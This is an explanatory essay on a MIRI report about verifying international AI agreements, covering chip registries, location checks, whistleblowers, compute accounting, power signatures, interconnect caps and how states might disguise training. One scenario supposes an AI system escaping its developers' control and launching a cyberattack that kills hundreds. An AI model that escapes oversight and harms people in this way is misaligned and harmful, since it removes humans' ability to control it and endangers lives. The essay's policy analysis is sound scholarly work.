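# Verifying international AI agreements: the Scher and Thiergart report

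## What the report asks and what it claims

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is a research report on how states could check each other's compliance with limits on artificial intelligence. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They conclude that such checking is likely feasible if governments want it badly enough and the monitored country gives inspectors some access.

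Thiergart founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024 and led the research. She supplied the initial ideas and directions, contributed some of the mechanisms and did some editing. Scher, who joined the team that July, did most of the writing and analysis. MIRI now lists Thiergart as a former research lead, while Scher still works there on verification. The report came out in November 2024. Scher and Thiergart posted it on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in June 2025. That version has 55 pages plus appendices. MIRI published an informal summary in March 2026.

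Scher and Thiergart write that the report's views are their own, not MIRI's. The difference shows mostly in tone. They write that a growing number of experts fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and that international agreements "may be required". MIRI's *Summary* ends with the institute's position that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Readers who reject that forecast can still use the analysis, which assumes only that some governments want limits and do not trust one another to keep them.

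### Chips, training and inference

A large AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Scher and Thiergart use for their calculations, has 405 billion weights. Pre-training, the first stage, gives a model its general abilities and has usually taken the most computation. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

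Developers do all of this on AI chips, specialised processors such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. Scher and Thiergart define AI chips using US export controls, which classify a chip by its total performance, its performance density or whether it is marketed for data centres. "Compute" can mean either the chips or the number of operations they perform. Yonadav Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of these chips, with fast connections between them, for weeks or months. Inference needs far fewer, and Scher and Thiergart put the minimum at around ten chips for some of the best models of 2024, although a group of about 128 may work more efficiently.

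Most AI chips can both train models and run them, and both tasks are basic arithmetic at the level of the chip. An inspector who walks through a hall of H100s can therefore tell that the owner could train a model there, but can tell little about whether the owner is doing so. Reading the code would reveal more, but the code and weights may be among a government's closest secrets. Scher and Thiergart compare their sensitivity to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

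### Verification, trust and enforcement

Scher and Thiergart use "verification mechanism" to mean a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by detecting violations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that warning of a violation should be reliable and should come before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage.

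Scher and Thiergart want verification procedures that make it hard for a government to lie without getting caught. Most of the mechanisms need the monitored state to take part, but none should depend on its honesty. For instance, a government declares how many chips it holds, and inspectors count them.

The Scher and Thiergart report does not cover enforcement (what the other parties do once they have caught a violator), withdrawal terms, or the sharing of benefits. A complete case for a treaty would have to address enforcement, since detection deters a state only if it expects a response. The report also does not focus on domestic regulation, although many of the same tools would serve it. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because companies have fewer resources than states and are more inclined to obey the law.

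Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to the question of how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement on AI development. Either might be tempted to cheat, because the gains from more capable AI go mainly to the country that builds it, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Each government may therefore race ahead even if both would prefer restraint.

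Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such an agreement may be unnecessary. If the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights, it could govern frontier development by domestic law, at least for a time. They also describe hypothetical futures in which an agreement might matter. In one, an AI system escapes its developers' control and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, after which the American and Chinese governments agree to restrict new training runs. In another, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war over the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The resulting inspections are mostly of American data centres.

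### Three goals, chosen as examples

Scher and Thiergart organise the methods around three policy goals:

- locating AI chips;
- confirming that known chips are not taking part in a large training run;
- confirming that evaluations of a model are authentic, so that a developer cannot submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses.

Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to show the range of available verification methods, and they explicitly don't claim that these are the best goals for an agreement. Locating chips comes first because so many other checks depend on it. They use the size of a training run as a proxy for danger, as the European Union's AI Act already did. They would prefer a rule against dangerous development itself, but think the science of AI safety is too immature to determine which development is dangerous. Evaluations measure a model's abilities more directly, though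 the science of evaluations is also immature.

Scher and Thiergart expect training compute to work as a stand-in for danger only for a limited time, because better algorithms will produce dangerous models from less and less compute. They also expect substantial danger from post-training and from inference on existing models, so a state could honour a cap on pre-training and still do something hazardous. They mention more ambitious goals but mostly leave them to others. These include a worldwide pause and a rule that every frontier project must follow a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's team has since drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would restrict certain research as well as the scale of training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines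 how to verify the research restrictions.

### The adversary and the political will

The cheater in this analysis is a state that has physical access to its own chips, spends billions of dollars on AI and may spend billions more on deceiving inspectors. The benchmark comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation study of how to protect model weights. The most capable class of attacker in that study runs operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

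This assumption rules out many simple checks. Power readings might distinguish training from inference at a law-abiding company, but a state could run its training 20% less efficiently to make the readings resemble inference, and could easily accept the loss. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take over eight years. They work through this target for one method, a cap on data flowing between small groups of chips, but not for a whole inspection regime. They add that weaker measures could still help when governments combine them.

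Scher and Thiergart pair this formidable opponent with an equally strong assumption about politics, that the major powers want coordination on AI about as much as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, "but globally". They don't argue that such a mood will arise, but all their feasibility estimates assume it.

### What the feasibility ratings mean

Each mechanism in the appendix has a rating and, usually, an estimate of the time needed to design and implement it. The tables have 114 rows in total.

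| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | The authors know of no major technological hurdle | A registry of who owns AI chips and where they are: under a year |
| Medium | Some innovation is necessary, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year | Repeating parts of a declared training run to confirm it: one to five years |
| Low | A very difficult technological project, or one that is particularly intractable politically | |

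The year of expert work covers only the missing innovation. Implementing a mechanism could take thousands more people, but the report treats that work as easy once the political will exists. A High rating for counting chips inside foreign data centres therefore means that people know how to do it, not that Beijing or Washington would allow it.

Scher and Thiergart call these "very optimistic assumptions". They describe their ratings as quick and preliminary, and report low confidence in most of them. The scale can be loose. For example, they rate an agreement to train AI systems to refuse to help violate treaties as Medium, but give a time estimate of "1–100? years". The ratings are best read as roughly separating what engineers already understand from what they would still have to invent.

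### Earlier proposals

The report builds on a small literature. In March 2023, Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the transcript could have produced the snapshots. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an untracked stock. Shavit acknowledged that the design had several unsolved technical problems, which he described for other researchers to work on.

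A month later, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how inspection had worked for nuclear weapons. The strongest nuclear systems had no known major failures. An earlier one, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. Baker concluded that two preparations could reduce the foreseeable difficulties with AI to a level that states had managed before: secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, and a limited inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. He also noted that treaties can fail for reasons other than verification.

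In August 2024 Wasil and colleagues grouped ten verification methods by what each requires. Satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers can be used without the suspected state's permission. Inspections need that permission, and automatic reporting by chips needs agreed rules on hardware. They also considered how a state might evade the methods, for example by putting a data centre underground.

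Shavit and Baker both focused on safeguards inside the chips. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing chips would probably not withstand a determined state, and that replacements would take years. Unlike Shavit and Baker, they ask what governments could do in the meantime with inspectors, cameras and code review.

### The argument in four premises

The authors do not number the steps of their case, but it rests on four claims:

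1. Inspectors can find and track AI chips.
2. They can establish well enough what those chips are doing.
3. Where the technology for checking is not ready, access can replace it.
4. States would grant that access in time.

The first two claims work together. If inspectors have accounted for nearly all AI chips and confirmed that those chips are busy with permitted work, no secret project has the hardware for a large training run. So "well enough" has a fairly definite meaning: the unexplained chip time must be too little for a violation. If inspectors missed a large stock of chips, a perfect record of all the others would not rule out a violation.

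Access matters because Scher and Thiergart concede that the vast majority of their verification approaches need years of research and development. An inspector can visit a data centre today, but a tamper-proof chip that reports its own location is still a long way off. In posts about the report in December 2024, Scher described substituting access for technology as a theme throughout the report, and wrote that low-tech methods with high access can "often" replace high-tech methods with low access. However, an inspector who reads code may learn secrets that a better chip would have kept hidden. Relying on access also leaves diplomats with much of the work that engineers would otherwise do. The abstract on MIRI's website, where Scher is the lead author, reflects this in an added condition, that access can substitute for technology "given sufficient political will from the relevant actors".

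The report's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that states would agree in time, which is the claim Scher and Thiergart argue for least. Accordingly, they conclude that verifying compliance with "many" agreements, though not all, is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", but that it requires substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries. They are more guarded about particular goals. They write that ruling out large training runs "appears difficult", and they doubt that any of their mechanisms would hold against superintelligent AI.

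Scher and Thiergart also worry that governments may not have enough time if they start work on verification only after a catastrophe. They estimate that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many mechanisms within months and sturdier ones within a few years. Scher wrote in the same posts that verification seemed harder the further he got into the details.

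## Finding declared and hidden AI chips

A government that wants to hide an AI project can remove chips from a declared data centre or leave some chips undeclared from the start. Existing methods could probably detect chips being removed. Chips that were never declared are much harder to find, and most of the serious objections to the first premise concern them.

### Counting chips by hand

In the low-technology route, each government first declares the data centres on its territory that house AI chips, counts the chips, and records each chip's owner and location in a registry. Every sale then requires an update to the registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners might also have to register buildings that hold no AI chips but could later house them. One possible threshold is a power draw of 1 megawatt (MW), enough for about 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of data centres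 would meet it.

Inspectors then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Suppose an operator has declared 5,000 chips at a site and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. Each chip an inspector picks from the list has a 98% chance of being there, so the chance of finding all 150 chips in a sample is about 0.98 to the power of 150, or 5%. Checking 3% of the chips would therefore reveal the removal about 95% of the time, provided the operator can't pass off one chip as another. A determined state could forge ordinary serial numbers, so the report proposes identifiers that are harder to forge, such as a secret key stored in the chip.

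An operator with enough warning of an inspection could bring chips back for the count and remove them afterwards. Between visits, inspectors would rely on cameras pointed at the chips and on fences with jointly monitored entrances. The cameras would also show whether anyone had added chips or tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart think that ordinary fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can monitor them, and that monitored entrances would take less than two years to set up. They would like governments to gather chips into fewer buildings. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

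New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones in 2024. Inspectors would audit inventories at these factories and compare output with declared capacity, and each company that handled a chip on its way to a data centre would document the transfer. Governments would also track the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to the report, these measures could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

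Inspecting a sample of chips from the registry cannot reveal chips that were never registered. Inspectors could compare a site's electricity use with what its registered chips should draw, which may expose extra chips in the same building. This comparison is difficult where old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers, share a power supply.

### Checking location by response time

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The chip is usually much closer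 than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and networks add delays. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by slowing the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Each server's limit defines a circle around it, so with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The timing helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. Each chip needs a private key, a secret number with which it signs its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can copy it to another device. The chip could then go to Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Singapore replies on time with a valid signature. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against a state that can take the chip apart.

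Scher and Thiergart rate the method as High on their feasibility scale and estimate that it would take two to four years to design and implement. Designing more secure chips would take at least two years, and those chips would take more than another year to make up a large share of the total. A tamper-proof box fitted around existing chips (a FlexHEG) might be quicker, but inspectors would first have to find the chips. The check may also require an internet connection, and it can't locate a chip that doesn't respond.

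*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of tracking, reports that response-time checks have already been demonstrated on H100s. That is good evidence that the timing works, but a demonstration on a cooperative owner's chips does not test whether a state could steal the key.

### Why track chips rather than buildings

A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW and would be difficult to hide, but a state could train one model across twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly the use of 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres in the world already exceeded 10 MW, so a site of this size would hardly stand out. Splitting the work would cost more, but they think a state could afford an increase of, say, 30%.

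Power use also becomes a weaker clue every year. The report cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 annually. At that rate, the same computation would need only about 2.3 MW per site two years later.

More than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a rule based on buildings would also send inspectors to many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and they come from a small number of factories.

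This is a good argument for starting at the factory, but doing so only helps with chips that inspectors have tracked since they were made. If a state has already hidden a stock of chips, inspectors have to find the building or someone who knows about it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring both chips and buildings. They think searching for buildings might be enough if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, or if the likely violators were companies instead of states.

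### What could reveal an undeclared site

Satellite photographs can show the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants. They are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and may not distinguish it from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment can help identify it. Infrared images may reveal a building that stays equally warm day and night. Wasil and colleagues think this heat is hard to hide, but note that a state could pump it into a large body of water. Customs data could show an unexplained surge in chip imports, but would miss chips made locally. Financial records could show large purchases, though shell companies could be used to hide them.

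Staff may know things that satellites cannot show, such as what a building is for. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to people who report violations and giving them reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. They also propose that inspectors interview staff on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. Both methods could be ready within a year and need no new technology. Governments could also keep track of the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture. If several of them disappeared from their usual work, that would justify further investigation, though it would not show what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such tracking raises privacy and sovereignty concerns.

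Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and call the effectiveness of each "unclear". Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A state can improve its odds of keeping a project secret by keeping it small. It can also stop employees from contacting inspectors, which is why Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person.

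Scher and Thiergart cite a domestic precedent for whistleblowing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case in 2016 for $415 million. But the US government protected those informants, while someone who exposed a secret state project would be defying their own government.

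Insiders have a mixed record of exposing violations of arms treaties. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons programme that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. One insider was enough to expose the programme, but by then it had been running for well over a decade and thousands of people had kept it secret. The convention had no inspectors they could have reported it to.

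Interviews have worked poorly where the state controlled the setting. Hans Blix, who led United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, told the Security Council in January 2003 that his team had asked eleven people for private interviews, and that all would speak only at an Iraqi government office or with an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so their refusal was not evidence of a violation. Both cases support the report's emphasis on asylum and neutral ground, but neither shows how often a programme with those protections would succeed.

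### Chips already sold, and chips smuggled

By 2024 companies had sold millions of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system that tracked them. Citing the research group Epoch AI, they put the number of high-performance chips in the low millions. They argue that few companies make the chips, and that strong laws, declarations and intelligence work could still locate "a significant fraction" of them.

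Accounting for a significant fraction of the chips may not be enough. If the world had two million such chips and inspectors accounted for 95%, the missing 5% would be 100,000 chips, enough for all twenty hidden sites in the example above. The missing chips would not all have the same owner, and many would be broken or forgotten, but inspectors could not assume that. The first premise is therefore much stronger for chips made after tracking begins than for those already sold.

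Smuggling adds to the stock of untracked chips. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He said that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. A registry would at least give investigators a list of chips to look for.

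Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their chips are. The original text required location checks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and offers a choice of methods, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits must be random or come at very short notice, because operators could otherwise move the evidence. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act.

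The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor in the House, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

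Even a reliable location check would not show who is using a chip. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could still pass every location check.

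### China's own chips

The American bill covers exported products, so it would not help count the chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is few by NVIDIA's standards, but it is enough for forty sites with 5,000 chips each. Huawei's chips are, however, less powerful than H100s.

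An agreement between the United States and China could deal with this by putting inspectors in Chinese factories as well as in Taiwanese and American ones. Without that access, other governments would have to estimate Chinese output from intelligence, and any error could conceal a stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart favour tighter export controls because they would leave fewer countries to monitor, but acknowledge that such controls could speed up China's own chip production. They also worry that highly capable AI might find new ways to make chips outside the inspected factories.

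### When fewer chips are enough

The report uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later. Automated AI research could speed this up further.

Inspection gets much harder as training needs fewer chips. If the threefold yearly gain continued, a training run that needed 100,000 chips in 2024 would need about 11,000 in 2026 and about 1,200 in 2028. To rule out such a run in 2028, inspectors with two million chips to track would have to account for more than 99.9% of them.

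Scher and Thiergart reply that monitoring must either start broad or expand over time to cover smaller groups of chips. They also point out that better algorithms help the owners of large data centres too, so those with the most chips may continue to have the most capable models. This helps if the danger comes from whichever model is most advanced, but not if any model above a fixed level of ability is dangerous, because the number of chips needed to reach that level keeps falling. MIRI's later draft treaty is meant to slow this fall by restricting some AI research, but inspectors could not verify compliance with those restrictions by counting chips.

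## Checking what the chips and models are doing

Inspectors who have found a country's chips still need to know what those chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart want data centre operators to show this through compute accounting. An operator declares how its chips were used, inspectors confirm as much of the declaration as they can, and the computing they can't confirm has to be too little for a banned training run.

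### Adding up the chip-hours

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a banned run needs 1 million, inspectors must verify permitted uses for at least 6.2 million, or about 86% of the total. The required share is higher if a state can spread a run across several sites. If it has ten such sites and inspectors verify 95% of the chip-hours at each, every site has 360,000 unverified chip-hours, which is too few for a banned run, but the ten together have 3.6 million, enough for three. To rule out a run spread across all ten, inspectors would have to verify more than 98.6% of the chip-hours.

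Inspectors also can't be sure how much computation a declared training run required. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accept that overhead as normal, the operator could run the job more efficiently than they assume and use the spare third of the chips' time for something else. Scher and Thiergart left this problem to a forthcoming study by Baker and colleagues. In that study, published in 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed estimating how efficiently a cluster could run a declared workload and how much power it should draw, then comparing the estimate with meter readings. They list that modelling among the open problems.

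### Confirming a declaration

Partial re-running uses training transcripts like those Shavit proposed, along with copies of the weights saved periodically during training. Inspectors pick short segments of the training, and a data centre that both sides trust re-runs them to check whether training from one saved copy produces the next. That data centre handles the code and weights but should report only whether the declaration is accurate. Building it may be hard, because any company in the chip supply chain could have planted a weakness in the hardware.

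Some of the obstacles have shrunk since 2024. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated calculation may not match exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts results within a tolerance, but a cheater could exploit that leeway. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of NVIDIA chip, given full details of the original set-up, though the experiments covered inference, not training. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side repeat the work on hardware it trusts and compare the results, which would avoid the need for a jointly trusted data centre. The operator must not be able to swap the data before such a check. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*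 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable into the building and recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. It estimates that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Activity signatures require less access. An inspector reads the code running on a group of chips while recording a signal such as their power draw. After that, the inspector monitors only the signal, and asks to see the code again if the readings differ from the recording or the operator introduces a new kind of workload. An operator who wants to cheat then has to imitate one particular permitted job, which is harder than making training look roughly like inference.

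A FlexHEG puts an AI chip and a second, secure processor in a box that destroys the AI chip if someone tampers with it. The secure processor could count the AI chip's operations, save snapshots of its memory or control which other chips it can exchange data with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the secure processor issue a receipt for every workload, so that an operator can show that the receipts add up to the site's full capacity.

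| Method | What it reveals to inspectors | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | In principle, only whether the declaration is true | 1–5 years |
| Activity signatures | Code during the recording, then only readings such as power draw | Under 2 years |
| FlexHEG | Whatever both sides program the processor to report | 1–3 years for existing chips, 2–5 for new ones |

### Tests of whether sensors can recognise training

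The studies that made Scher and Thiergart optimistic about signatures did not involve an operator trying to cheat. Several researchers tested that case in 2026.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (inference and idling), then tested it on training disguised in five ways, for instance by alternating it with inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

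The recording of permitted work was the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely, and its behaviour on permitted work showed no sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore have to be certain that nothing else is running while they record, and Scher and Thiergart concede that it could be difficult to know whether the code inspectors read is the code on the chips. False alarms could also be numerous. At one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 an hour, although that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and the operator in the test did not adapt to the detector.

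*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests detection against a cheater who adapts. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the cheater could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection rates for disguises new to the classifier ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips at once, which is closer to what a large run would look like. But the readings come from the chip itself, so an operator who controls the software could forge them. The approach therefore depends on tamper-resistant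 hardware that inspectors do not yet have.

A power meter on a building's supply cable would be outside the operator's control. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and communicating, which draws less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. The disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%. That is far more than the 20% penalty Scher and Thiergart worried about, but far less than the hundredfold slowdown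 they wanted. The method has not been tested in a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

### Combining the methods

Drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification for projects that run thousands of chips for months. Three layers rely on people and three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters paired with re-running work on a secure cluster. A complete version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance without the others. It would have to show that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that evaluation results are genuine, that known data centres have no spare computing time, and that nobody has hidden chips.

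Scher and Thiergart found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified, but concluded that states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Inspectors would need, for example, ways to detect data and code written to defeat re-running and to check that a chip's physical layout matches its published design. The 2026 sensor experiments solve neither problem.

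*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets a demanding standard for a quick system, which must do at least one of three things: prove that declared work takes up more than 95% of computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-run outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that could do any of them.

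### Limiting the data that leaves a pod

Scher and Thiergart think an interconnect limit may be one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon. It requires only networking equipment, cameras and inspections, with no access to code. The report's table gives a development time of under one year, but its detailed discussion gives under two years.

The limit exploits a difference in how much data training and inference move. In ordinary large-scale training, each pod of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step the pods average their gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for the weights. There is one gradient per weight, so a full set is about as large as the model. A pod that only runs the model takes in and sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. The report calculates a limit for Llama 3.1 405B on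 pods of 128 H100s:

| Activity | Calculation | Data rate per pod, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 405 billion gradients × 16 bits, every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
| Text inference | 40,000 tokens (word fragments) a second × 17 bits | 85 KB/s |
| Distributed training | 131 GB/s ÷ 10,000 | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed cap | 13.1 MB/s ÷ about 100 | 125 KB/s |

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but distributed training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could compress their gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often, which together would cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of 10,000. Capping bandwidth at 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second, or Mbps) would still make such a run take about 100 times as long, while leaving enough for text inference.

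They also consider a cheater who gives each pod different layers of one very deep model, so the pods exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Even with a further hundredfold saving, the cap would limit 128 pods to about 1,250 tokens a second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

The figures are rough because the inference rate is scaled up from tests on 16 chips to 128, and the compression estimate comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden transmitters, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's could defeat the cap. The report suggests enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

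Loading Llama under the cap would take about 75 days. The pods therefore need occasional fast transfers, perhaps through a physical switch that opens every 48 hours, but Scher and Thiergart leave the design to future work. This omission is significant because a connection that stays open long enough to load a model can also carry a full set of gradients. At Llama's pace, a pod would take almost 28,000 training steps between openings, compared with at most 500 in the experiments the report cites. Such long gaps would probably hurt training badly, but inspectors would still have to check what passed through the connection.

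### Better distributed training

Distributed training has improved since the report came out. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 participants trained together over the internet, each using eight B200 chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls such community projects decentralised, to distinguish them from training across several clusters. Covenant's developers compressed gradients 146-fold with little loss of quality, more than the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart had assumed.

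MIRI's researchers took six papers to a workshop in 2026. One of them, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), simulates what a developer could train on small, unregistered groups of chips. Each group had at most the computing power of 16 H100s and a 100 Mbps internet connection, and training could last about two years. Hardware worth $1.6 million was enough for 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 required $31 million of hardware, or 34 groups with a total of 544 chips, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 required $3.8 billion.

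The resulting models would be worse than those figures suggest. Rahman estimates that the largest run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The simulation also relies on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of a model, and extrapolates to as much as 300 times that size and 250 times that many copies. Rahman considers the costs at the top of the range uncertain, but not the finding that distributed training can cross the thresholds.

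This is mostly a problem for finding hidden chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections together would make an illicit distributed training operation very unlikely to stay secret. For declared pods, Rahman's results give some support to the interconnect limit. Rahman's 100 Mbps connection (12.5 MB/s) is almost as fast as the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart thought distributed training would need. At 10 Mbps, the price of a 10^25 FLOP run rises from $30.7 million to $2.79 billion, and the proposed cap is a tenth of that speed. Larger pods would do better than Rahman's groups of 16, so these prices do not apply to them directly. A cap would not help against hidden sites, because their owners could buy ordinary broadband.

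### Does the size of a training run still matter?

Even a cap that worked perfectly might prevent a pod from sending out images and video, which contain far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods text-only and watching the others more closely, or letting pods receive images but send only text.

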